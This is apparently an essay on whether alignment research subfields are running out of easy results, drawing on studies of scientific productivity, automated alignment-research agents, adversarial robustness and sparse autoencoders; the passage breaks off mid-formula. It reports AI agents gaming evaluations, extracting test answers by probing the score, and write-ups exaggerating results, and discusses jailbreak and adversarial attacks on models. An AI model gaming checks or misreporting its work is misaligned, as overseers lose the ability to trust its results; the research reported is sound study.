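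The essay also offers a psychological explanation. A researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start and turns to something easier will justify the choice afterwards. The essay proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because they more often see a way to start. It assumes that most alignment work avoids the important problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

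If this account is right, published papers give a distorted picture of research productivity. Alice's months of work produce no paper, so a count of papers leaves out both her effort and her failure. Problems that many people have tried and failed to solve will look untried. One reader therefore suggested that researchers write up their null results.

The account doesn't imply that easy results are running out. Bob stays because he keeps finding them, and he can move to another easy problem when they stop. A field of researchers like Bob could publish steadily for years without making progress on its hard problems. One respondent disputed the essay's pessimism but agreed that plenty of easy work was left, and thought it worth doing.

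The strongest objection to the essay came from a reader who cited the history of AI. For years, many language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, but that work led to today's language models. An easy line of work can therefore lead to the hard problem, and it may be impossible to tell in advance which lines of work will. The reader thought interpretability might turn out this way. The essay's author partly agreed, and replied that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

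Others pointed out that people can also stay too long on a hard problem. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be at least partly wrong. Several leading research programmes of 2018 have also made little progress since. On this view, Bob's small results are useful because he can tell from them whether he is making any progress.

A reply from the MATS fellowship contradicted the essay's claim that the field's choice of problems was partly due to recruitment through student clubs. The reply reported that only about 20% of the fellowship's recent participants were undergraduates and roughly half were working professionals. This weakens the essay's explanation of how the field came to prefer easy problems, but not its argument that funders reward visible results.

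Several people in the discussion recognised the incentives from their own careers. One junior researcher had stopped trying to publish constantly and was happier for it, but said that short grants make this hard because recipients have to show progress. Another had tried to work on the hard problems several times without funding and burned out each time. These accounts are good evidence that the pressure exists, but people who felt it were more likely to reply, so we can't tell how common it is.

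Researchers' testimony is most informative about what they observed directly, such as how long a project took, which tools it used and why they abandoned the previous project. It is much less reliable on how many easy results remain, because researchers can't observe results that haven't been found. Those who stay in a subfield are disproportionately people who still find it productive, and those who left may blame the subfield when the real problem was the project they chose.

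A forecast like the one from 2022 would be much more useful if it named particular results and how long each should take. Researchers in a subfield could list twenty results they considered easy, estimate the weeks of work for each, and a year later record which ones people had attempted or achieved and how much work each took. If the easy results on each new list took longer than those on the last, despite better tools, that would be some evidence of fishing out. If nobody had attempted the results on a list, that would only show where researchers had chosen to work.

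## Experiments that change access to earlier work or the amount of search

A promising subfield attracts people, tools and money at the same time, so we can't tell from trends whether it is getting crowded or running out of easy results. We can learn more from an outside change that alters one thing, such as access to an earlier result, for reasons unrelated to how promising the work is.

Economists usually compare the affected research with similar research that the change didn't reach, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose each paper in a set gets 10 citations a year. After the cell lines behind those papers become easy to order, the figure rises to 12, while over the same years it falls from 10 to 8 for comparable papers. Economists would attribute four citations per paper per year to the easier access, because without it they would have expected a fall to 8.

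The subtraction removes anything the two groups share, including fishing out. If discoveries were getting harder every year for both sets of papers, the estimate would still be four. So these studies can show that access to earlier work helps later researchers, but not that it helps enough to make up for the loss of easy results. They can also overstate the effect of access when researchers move between the groups. If opening up one strain of mice draws ten researchers away from another strain, the measured difference is twenty, even though the total amount of research hasn't changed.

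### Easier access to cells, mice and genes

Biologists who want to build on a paper often need the physical materials it used. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which certify these materials and supply them to other scientists. Materials often reach a centre long after the paper came out, and often for reasons unrelated to the materials, so Furman and Stern could compare citations to the paper before and after the deposit.

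The materials deposited in these centres aren't typical, and Furman and Stern found that this selection explains part of their influence. But depositing them also led to more follow-on work, and the effect grew over time. Stern told MIT News that making materials available lowers the cost of the next generation of results and makes them more precise. This is a clear case of earlier research making later research easier, though a citation doesn't show what the citing scientist would have worked on otherwise.

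In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that loosened the intellectual property restrictions on academics who worked with certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't affect. Murray and colleagues found significantly more follow-on research on the mice covered by the agreements, driven mainly by scientists exploring more varied lines of work. More new researchers also entered, and scientists didn't create fewer new kinds of mice, although defenders of strong restrictions might have feared they would.

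This is the most encouraging of the biological results for anyone thinking of joining an established subfield. Opening access to the mice seems to have added new questions to study. If it had only let more people work through the same short list, we would expect the extra papers to follow familiar lines.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated how much intellectual property restrictions reduce follow-on work. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes, and held intellectual property over those it sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again. Williams compared these genes with others that the public project had sequenced over the same period. Celera's genes had about 20–30% less follow-on research and product development. The gap remained in 2009, years after the restrictions had ended, so a short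 delay in access can have lasting effects on what people work on.

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents, unlike Celera's restrictions, had no important effect on later research, on average. This may be because a patent publishes the gene's sequence, while Celera sold access to its sequences.

### After a leading scientist dies

A subfield can also be hard to enter because of the people already in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with the subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. A death removes a leader but leaves the published results in place, so this comparison comes close to separating the effect of the people in a subfield from the effect of its existing results.

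The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers. Everyone else published about 8% more, and these additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many were by people new to the subfield, and they drew on different earlier literature.

These subfields therefore still had good results to find while the leader was alive, at least for people with a different background. An insider who had worked through the leader's programme might have honestly reported that the easy results were gone. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. If so, the subfield may have had too few of the right people, which is a different problem from fishing out or ordinary crowding.

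An alignment subfield might open up in a similar way when its best-known team leaves for other work. That would be a much weaker experiment than one based on scientists' deaths, which rarely depend on how promising their subfield is. A team may leave because its subfield has become unpromising.

### The streetlight effect

Earlier results also influence which questions later researchers ask. Under the streetlight effect, named after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best, people search where they already have information. (The critical essay from 2024 uses the same image for alignment researchers who prefer tractable problems.)

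A hypothetical example shows how accurate information can do harm. Five researchers each choose one of five projects. One project is worth 10, one is worth 6 and three are worth 1, but nobody knows which is which. If they choose at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds the best project, and everyone can then switch to it. Now suppose an early study shows which project is worth 6. The other four are worth 3.25 on average, so all five researchers choose the project worth 6, and nobody finds the one worth 10. Over three rounds each researcher earns 18, compared with about 21 without the early study.

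*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2024) reports an online laboratory experiment in which participants searched among projects of uncertain value. In some versions, they learned the true value of one project. When that project was attractive but not the best, the information could lower individual payoffs by 17% and make the group 54% less likely to find the best project, compared with having no data. The paper also includes evidence from genetics, where data on moderately promising targets delayed valuable discoveries by 1.6 years on average, but this evidence is only suggestive because the data were not assigned at random.

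Access to earlier work made research more varied in the case of the mice because the agreements made a tool cheaper to use for whatever question a scientist had in mind. The data in the laboratory had the opposite effect because they showed people which project paid off, so people stopped exploring the others. Published code may therefore spread alignment researchers across more questions, while a leaderboard may concentrate them on fewer, even if the same team releases both.

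The streetlight effect also closely resembles fishing out. Researchers concentrate on a middling project, get less and less from it, and conclude that the subfield is nearly exhausted, even though no one has tried its best project.

### How far biology carries over

Cell lines have to be grown, checked and shipped, but alignment researchers can copy code or an openly released model in minutes. They already have, for free, much of the kind of access that the resource centres provide. Opening up closed resources, such as an AI company's internal data, might have effects closer to those in the gene study. Releasing another shared interpretability tool might have a much smaller effect, because several already exist.

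The subject of study also changes faster in alignment than in biology. A gene that Celera sequenced in 2000 is the same today, so the benefits of earlier work can build up over many years, as they did for deposited materials. An alignment method may stop working on the next generation of models before many people have built on it. Biology is also a far larger field. When access to a mouse improves, many laboratories might want it, but a new alignment dataset on a narrow topic may have only a handful of potential users.

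The biological studies mostly counted papers, citations or products, and none measured whether medicine improved as much as research did. A new tool could bring an alignment subfield more papers, more varied topics and more newcomers without making any AI model safer. The direction of the access effect probably carries over to alignment, but I would not use the 20–30% figure for anything there.

### Nine agents on one problem

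Anyone who pays for the computing power can assign more AI agents to a fixed problem or restart them with different information. Nobody can run a comparable experiment with human researchers, such as repeating a decade of biology with twice as many scientists.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

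Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours in total. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, the same money would buy 120 hours, about as long as two people work in seven eight-hour days.

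By the usual definition, a score well above 0.23 was an easy result in 2026 because a week of cheap work was enough to get it, although it didn't look easy to the two people who had just spent a week on the problem.

The agents that reached 0.97 had each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without suggestions soon converged on a few approaches, especially training the model on its own outputs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still scored almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, which would be a little under 0.69. Its gain over the baseline was only about 60% of the first team's.

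Both teams had the same number of agents, the same model and the same earlier results. Fishing out can't explain the shortfall, because the other team found results that the undirected team missed. This is some of the clearest evidence of crowding in alignment research, but each side had only one team, so luck could explain part of the gap.

### What the curve of gains can show

A curve that flattened early would suggest that the agents had used up the easy improvements. Wen and colleagues found that better scores at first came with more complicated methods, but later scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. The agents also did well with very different methods. Five methods described in the study scored between 0.62 and 0.93, and they rely on things including the model's internal activity, the order of the training examples and how much the model learns from each example.

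The best score so far also rises just because attempts accumulate, as in Kortum's model, and agents could submit as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but repeated scoring on the same test can still inflate an honest method's score.

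As a stricter check, Wen and colleagues tested the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences explains the lack of a clear improvement, but also note that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

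If we count only results that transfer, the agents found far fewer than the original curve suggests, and we can't tell from that curve whether such results were getting harder to find.

### Ten problems and one missing library

In August 2026, Anthropic repeated the approach with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten alignment failures mentioned earlier. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes. Each method was scored by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed.

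Progress varied widely between problems. For reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the stated goal instead of doing what the user wants), 44 attempts closed 96% of the gap. For deception, 163 attempts closed 82%. For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 221 attempts closed only 26%. The three problems had different benchmarks and often different target models, so these figures can't be used to rank them by difficulty. But they do show that a subfield can have many easy results left on one problem and few on a related one.

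The sycophancy agents also used more similar methods than most. Of their methods, 98% had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. To find out whether the problem was hard or the agents were all looking in one place, Anthropic ran a further test on sycophancy and power seeking in which an agent could proceed only if another model judged its idea sufficiently new. These runs scored at least as well as ordinary runs. In a separate audit based on open-ended conversations, however, the newer method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so the agents' focus on similar methods had hidden a better one for power seeking but apparently not for sycophancy.

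Across all ten failures, teams that explored more widely didn't make faster progress, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to contradict the April result. The August agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, and either difference might have made varied starting points less useful. The safest reading is that duplication can greatly slow a team of agents but doesn't always do so.

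One experiment within alignment tested the effect of access to the survey. Agents working on sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't. In another comparison, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results on a forum, up from 17.1% without it. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was a single run, so Anthropic treats these figures as suggestive.

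These results may well understate the value of earlier work, because an agent without the survey still has whatever its model learned about sycophancy during training. For the same reason, hiding papers published after 2022 doesn't limit an agent to what was known in 2022. If it did, an excellent way to measure fishing out would be to give the same agent collections of papers that end at different dates and compare how much effort the next improvement takes.

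The methods transferred better than in April. On all ten failures, the leading methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in a conversational audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Agents can therefore find easy results that matter for a frontier model, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

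### Faster searchers and harder problems

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure skill at searching separately from skill at writing code. The model under test, or a human expert, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude, and a fixed coding agent carries out the experiments. The eight machine learning tasks include one kind of work familiar in alignment, making models withstand adversarial prompts. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

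Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

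Final scores have risen more slowly. Relative to the expert's result, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without speeding up. So recent models reach an expert's score much sooner, but don't improve on it correspondingly more in the time they have left. This may be because improvements within a task get harder as the easy ones run out. It could also be an effect of the scoring scale, since a doubled score doesn't necessarily mean twice as much progress on every task.

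The tasks have quick, reliable feedback by design. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, run by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing to invent a training technique, and the results were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 didn't improve performance.

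Here, 75 times as much computing as in a TasteVal attempt wasn't enough, even though this problem also had a score, so a result that is easy to check isn't necessarily easy to get. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated what they had found. Newer models that probably remembered the human paper did better but still fell short of it, as did Fable 5 when it had the paper's text. This is only one invention, and these agents are improving quickly, but knowing that a result exists evidently doesn't always make it easy to reproduce.

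### What remains for a human entrant

Anthropic compared the August agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But across 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so another person's idea would have added very little on these problems.

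Suppose a newcomer could spend a year on easily checked problems and publish six results, four of which somebody else would have reached anyway. Or they could spend it on problems that are hard to check and publish two results that nobody else would have found. Either year has a counterfactual value of two results. If agents then start to find all six of the easily checked results, that year is worth nothing and the other is still worth two. A newcomer who chooses well will publish a third as much as before without adding any less. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody finds a way to automate the checking.)

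For a newcomer, this does amount to easy results running out, but only in part of the subfield. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety proposals from 1 to 5, then used the scores the researchers felt confident about to build pairs with one preferred proposal. Other researchers agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write proposals from the 2025 literature and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched people on broad directions but fell well behind on concrete approaches.

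Both tests measure agreement with human researchers, who could all be wrong, so they don't prove that people choose better problems. But they suggest that people and agents would choose different ones, which by itself gives a human entrant some counterfactual value. People also still make most of these choices. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026 notes that people set research priorities at AI companies and judge which ideas to pursue.

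Agents may also leave later researchers better records than people do. An agent's logs preserve the failed attempts that people seldom publish, and Wen and colleagues expect these logs to save others from repeating the same mistakes. The logs can only do this if someone can trust them. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but Owen and Bye had to check every result because the write-ups were misleading.

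A newcomer could instead turn a vague problem into one that agents can work on by building a good way to measure progress. Wen and colleagues think building such measures is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. If they are right, agents with one well-made set of tests and some computing power could produce more results than years of direct work. They would need more than one benchmark, because when Anthropic's agents optimised a single one, their findings didn't generalise.

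## Case history: robustness to adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness, the oldest of the three subfields, already has a good way to measure progress. Its standard problem has barely changed since 2018, so we can see how yearly gains changed as researchers published thousands of papers.

### A small, fixed problem

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard problem, an attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which usually leaves the object easy for a person to recognise. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Nobody can check every possible change, so testers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. These attacks can miss changes that would fool the model,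 so published scores can be too high but not too low.

An ordinary image classifier labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly but none of the images an attacker has altered. The most successful defense is adversarial training, in which developers search for changes to the training images that make the model misclassify them, then train it to label the changed images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

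*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for this problem. Croce and colleagues run the same automated attacks on every model, independently of the people who built it. The table below shows the best score by the end of each year. It combines the list they publish with their software and a fuller copy of the leaderboard, from about early 2024, on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website.

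| Year | Best robust accuracy | Best without extra training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 58.1% |

The record rose by 22.5 percentage points between the first strong defence in 2018 and March 2021, or about 7.5 points a year. Over the next three years or so it rose by 7.2 points, a little over 2 a year. When Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest of its 98 models for this problem dated from 2024. (Bunzel gives one of them 75.3%, which would be the record. Croce and colleagues' list gives it 73.1%, probably because a stronger test lowered its score.)

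Meanwhile, the literature grew much faster. Carlini's (2018) list of papers on adversarial examples had passed 1,000 entries by late 2019. Croce and colleagues put the total at more than 3,000 by about 2021, and Waseda University's *New pages* gives 13,697 for September 2025, when Carlini's list stopped updating. A continuation by Waseda University (2026) found another 2,806 in the following year. Researchers went from publishing roughly 1,000 papers a year to nearly 3,000, while the yearly gain on the leaderboard fell by more than two thirds.

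This apparent steep fall in research productivity is based on a count of papers, most of which weren't about this problem. Only 14 of the 75 defended models in Croce and colleagues' list come from 2023 or 2024. If we divide the gains by leaderboard entries instead of papers, each entry up to 2022 added an average of about 0.4 points to the record and each later one about 0.5, so productivity didn't fall by that measure. Entries are a poor measure of effort too, since the later ones used far more images and computing power, but they suggest that part of the slowdown came from people working on other things.

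The size of the slowdown depends on the unit here as well. The record-holder's error rate fell by 40% in the first three years and by 21% in the next three, so progress by this measure halved instead of falling by two thirds. The leading models have also become better at classifying unaltered images, which the robust score doesn't measure, going from 87.1% correct in 2018 to 93.7% in 2024. Bunzel's best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on these images by several points.

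### Ideas, data and computing power

The last column of the table is the best evidence that this subfield is running out of easy results. Without extra images, researchers gained 13 points by October 2020 through better training objectives, larger networks and careful tuning. They have gained about one point since.

Another possible explanation is that researchers largely stopped trying. Extra images gave bigger improvements, so a team that wanted the record had little reason to work without them. The column doesn't show how much of the standstill came from a lack of ideas and how much from too few attempts.

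Many of the extra images were synthetic. In 2021, a team trained a large network with 100 million generated images and reached 66.1%. In 2023, another team reached 70.7% with the same network design and half as many images, which came from a better image generator. Robustness researchers had the idea of training on generated images, but much of the later gain came from people who were trying to make better pictures. Progress in another field can thus make a subfield easier even if the subfield's own earlier results contribute little.

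Adding computing power alone improves robustness only slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models and found that the best accuracy grew in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computing power would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. However, they used at most a million synthetic images, and extra computing power helps more when there are new images to train on.

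Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with up to 500 million images. They worked out how to divide fixed resources between a larger network and more training images, and found that the previous record-holders had made their network too large. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same resources, scored 71.6%, up from the previous 70.7%. Using more resources raised the score to 73.7%. So about 0.9 points of the 3-point gain came from using the same resources better, and 2.1 came from adding more.

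They estimate that scaling up current methods to match people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their record took. A better method could make this forecast irrelevant. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and concluded that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than scale. Researchers may still find good ideas, even if they have already found the easy ones.

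Part of the remaining gap can't be closed because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater, judged this to be true of 727 of the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the team's best model. In some, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full benchmark, which is roughly where their forecasts level off. A model that reached 90% would then look stuck ten points short of a solution because of flawed test images. The field has reached only 74%, so this flaw explains little of the slowdown so far.

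### Why early results didn't last

Many published defences did not work. Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner studied the defences that appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Carlini recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving* that the vast majority did not improve robustness. They only made harmful changes to inputs harder to find with the usual tests, and slightly modified tests found them.

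It is easy to overestimate a defence against adversarial inputs. The defence has to withstand every attack within the rules, but its inventors can try only some of them, and a badly chosen test can make a weak defence look strong. Inventors who have spent months on an idea also have little wish to see it fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise inventors to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished.

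Their other advice has had the most lasting influence on the subfield. A paper should state what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because otherwise nobody can prove its claims wrong. It should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and include tests designed for that defence, since existing tests were designed for earlier ones.

These standards didn't end the problem. Carlini's copy of the leaderboard includes five defences from 2019 and 2020, three of them published at major conferences, that score between 0% and 7.4%. A 2021 model scored 71.3% on the standard tests and 64.2% on a more suitable one. The model would have led the leaderboard until 2024 if the first score had stood. Results can also fail to replicate. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a method with a published score of 63.6%, checked their work carefully, and got 59.9%.

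Publication counts are a badly misleading measure of research productivity in this history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty researchers publish twenty defences in a year, of which two work. A few years later, stricter testing takes up much of their time, and the same twenty people publish five in a year, of which four work. Publications have fallen by three quarters, but the number of working defences has doubled. Later researchers could not build on the early defences that failed, except by learning what to avoid.

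A newcomer today therefore has to do more work before publishing, but wastes less time building on defences that don't work. They can also download more than 80 robust models and test a new one with a few lines of code. However, Croce and colleagues exclude several kinds of defence, such as those that behave randomly, because no standard test measures their robustness reliably, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. Researchers who want to be listed have a reason to keep improving adversarial training even if a different approach would work better.

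### The same name for a harder problem

In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that progress was slow even on "toy" problems like the image problem, and that the move to language models made matters worse. They give three reasons.

The new problems are harder to define. An image classifier fails when it names the wrong object, but a chatbot fails when it produces something harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker can change. Limiting the attacker to small changes makes sense for images, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but developers want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests however they are worded.

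Making models robust to adversarial inputs is hard because developers need to find a model's worst failures before they can train them away. Automated searches find these failures well in image models. In language models, people still find failures that the searches miss, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know about.

Robustness is also harder to evaluate in language models. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. A defence can score perfectly by refusing every request, so researchers also have to measure whether the model is still useful. Companies update their models without announcing it, so two teams may have tested different systems under the same name.

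Machine unlearning, one of the paper's six case studies, now refers to a different problem than it did originally. It first meant removing the influence of a single training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Exact solutions to that problem exist. With language models, researchers use the same term for removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for making bioweapons, while leaving the rest of biology intact. They can no longer define success by comparison with a model that never saw a particular example, and people keep recovering knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. These years of failures don't show that researchers have used up the easy results, because the exact solutions were for the original problem.

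The paper therefore describes researchers redefining the problem rather than running out of easy results. They took up a new question, which was difficult from the start, before they had finished with the old one.

We can check this by looking at how hard it is to match an old record now. By 2020, two teams had come within a percentage point of the 2018 record using a much smaller network and methods designed for fast training. In 2021, another team reached 58.5% with the same small network design and synthetic images. Earlier work had made the 2018 result much easier to reproduce, even as new records were becoming harder to set. We can't make the same check for jailbreaks, because there is no fixed test from several years ago whose scores still mean the same thing.

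Rando and colleagues also report objections to their view. One is that the field has finally taken on the real problem. On this view, researchers always knew that tiny changes to pixels were a simplification, and they chose not to invent a similar one for chatbots. This is a good defence of the choice of problem, but progress could still have become harder to see.

One argument is that complete robustness may be unnecessary. Companies combine several safeguards and keep some of the details secret, which makes successful attacks rarer. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but object that outsiders can't test such systems properly. Which side is right depends on whether a single successful attack could do serious harm.

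Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst attacks. Where models have improved, some of the gain may come from their larger size rather than from defence research. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data on small language models trained as classifiers. The computing power needed to push attacks below a 10% success rate rose in proportion to model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed only about four times as much. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and findings from other studies are mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers also do better with more computing power, so a larger model that resists last year's attack may not resist one that uses more computing power.

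Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to narrow, formal problems. For a newcomer, defining such a problem for language models could be worth more than building another defence that nobody can compare with earlier ones. Progress may be limited, since a decade of work hasn't solved the image problem, but researchers there can at least tell which defences failed and how far the others got.

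## Case history: interpretability and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have never had a score like robust accuracy, which meant the same thing in 2024 as in 2018. But in December 2022 Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a list of 200 problems graded by difficulty, so there is a record of which results looked easy before other people tried to get them. Less than a year later the subfield turned to sparse autoencoders, and by March 2025 Nanda's own team was moving away from them.

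### Two hundred problems

Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a neural network, was young and full of easy results. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he divided the problems into nine areas and graded them from A (easiest) to D (hardest). One A problem is to explain how a small network sorts a list of numbers. Another is to check whether a circuit (a set of components that together do one job) found in one language model also appears in others. Nanda notes that people can copy almost all the code from the original study, so the second problem was easy only because somebody had already done the harder part.

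Volunteers record their work in a shared spreadsheet, which its maker hoped would also help people avoid duplicating one another's work (*Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*). By July 2023 it listed work on only 12 of the 200 problems, according to a prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). In September 2024 the market's few traders, betting play money, expected the share to reach 23% by the start of 2025.

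The table counts the finished work that *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* listed in September 2025 for the first 98 problems. One entry in each of the first two rows is doubtful.

| Difficulty | Problems | With finished work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| B | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Harder (B–C to D) | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Mixed (A–B or A–C) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

So people took the easy problems first. The pattern also holds within one area. Among the 33 problems about small algorithmic tasks such as sorting and addition, volunteers listed work on 6 of the 9 A problems, 5 of the 11 B problems and 1 of the 13 harder ones.

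The grades don't explain everything, though. Volunteers listed nothing for the 16 B problems about toy language models. Either Nanda misjudged how hard those were, or people preferred algorithmic tasks, where a right answer is easier to recognize.

All the finished work with a recognisable date is from 2023 or the first half of 2024, although people were still signing up for problems in 2025. Perhaps the remaining problems were too hard, or researchers had moved on to autoencoders, or nobody updated the spreadsheet. We can't tell, because the spreadsheet doesn't include hours of work or failed attempts. About eight of the 98 problems have only a note from somebody who had started, and we don't know whether these people got stuck or lost interest. The list therefore supports the first half of the fishing-out story, that people pick the easy results first, but it can't show how much more work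 the next ones take.

Researchers could still learn more from the problem list by giving its untouched problems to today's AI agents and recording the cost. If agents can now solve a C-rated problem as cheaply as a student solved an A-rated one in 2023, the C-rated problem has become easier, though perhaps because of better AI rather than earlier interpretability work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

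A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs a single number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued against the obvious approach of studying a network one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron's output changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret alone. But if only one concept is active at a time, we can tell which by multiplying the two neurons' outputs by the matching numbers in each direction and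 adding the products. The sum is 1 for the active concept and −0.5 for the other two.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without being told the concepts. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a layer's activity. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of features, f, and then uses them to rebuild x:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and d, with the columns of D kept to a fixed length, to make this quantity small:

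‖x − x̂‖² + c × (sum of the features)

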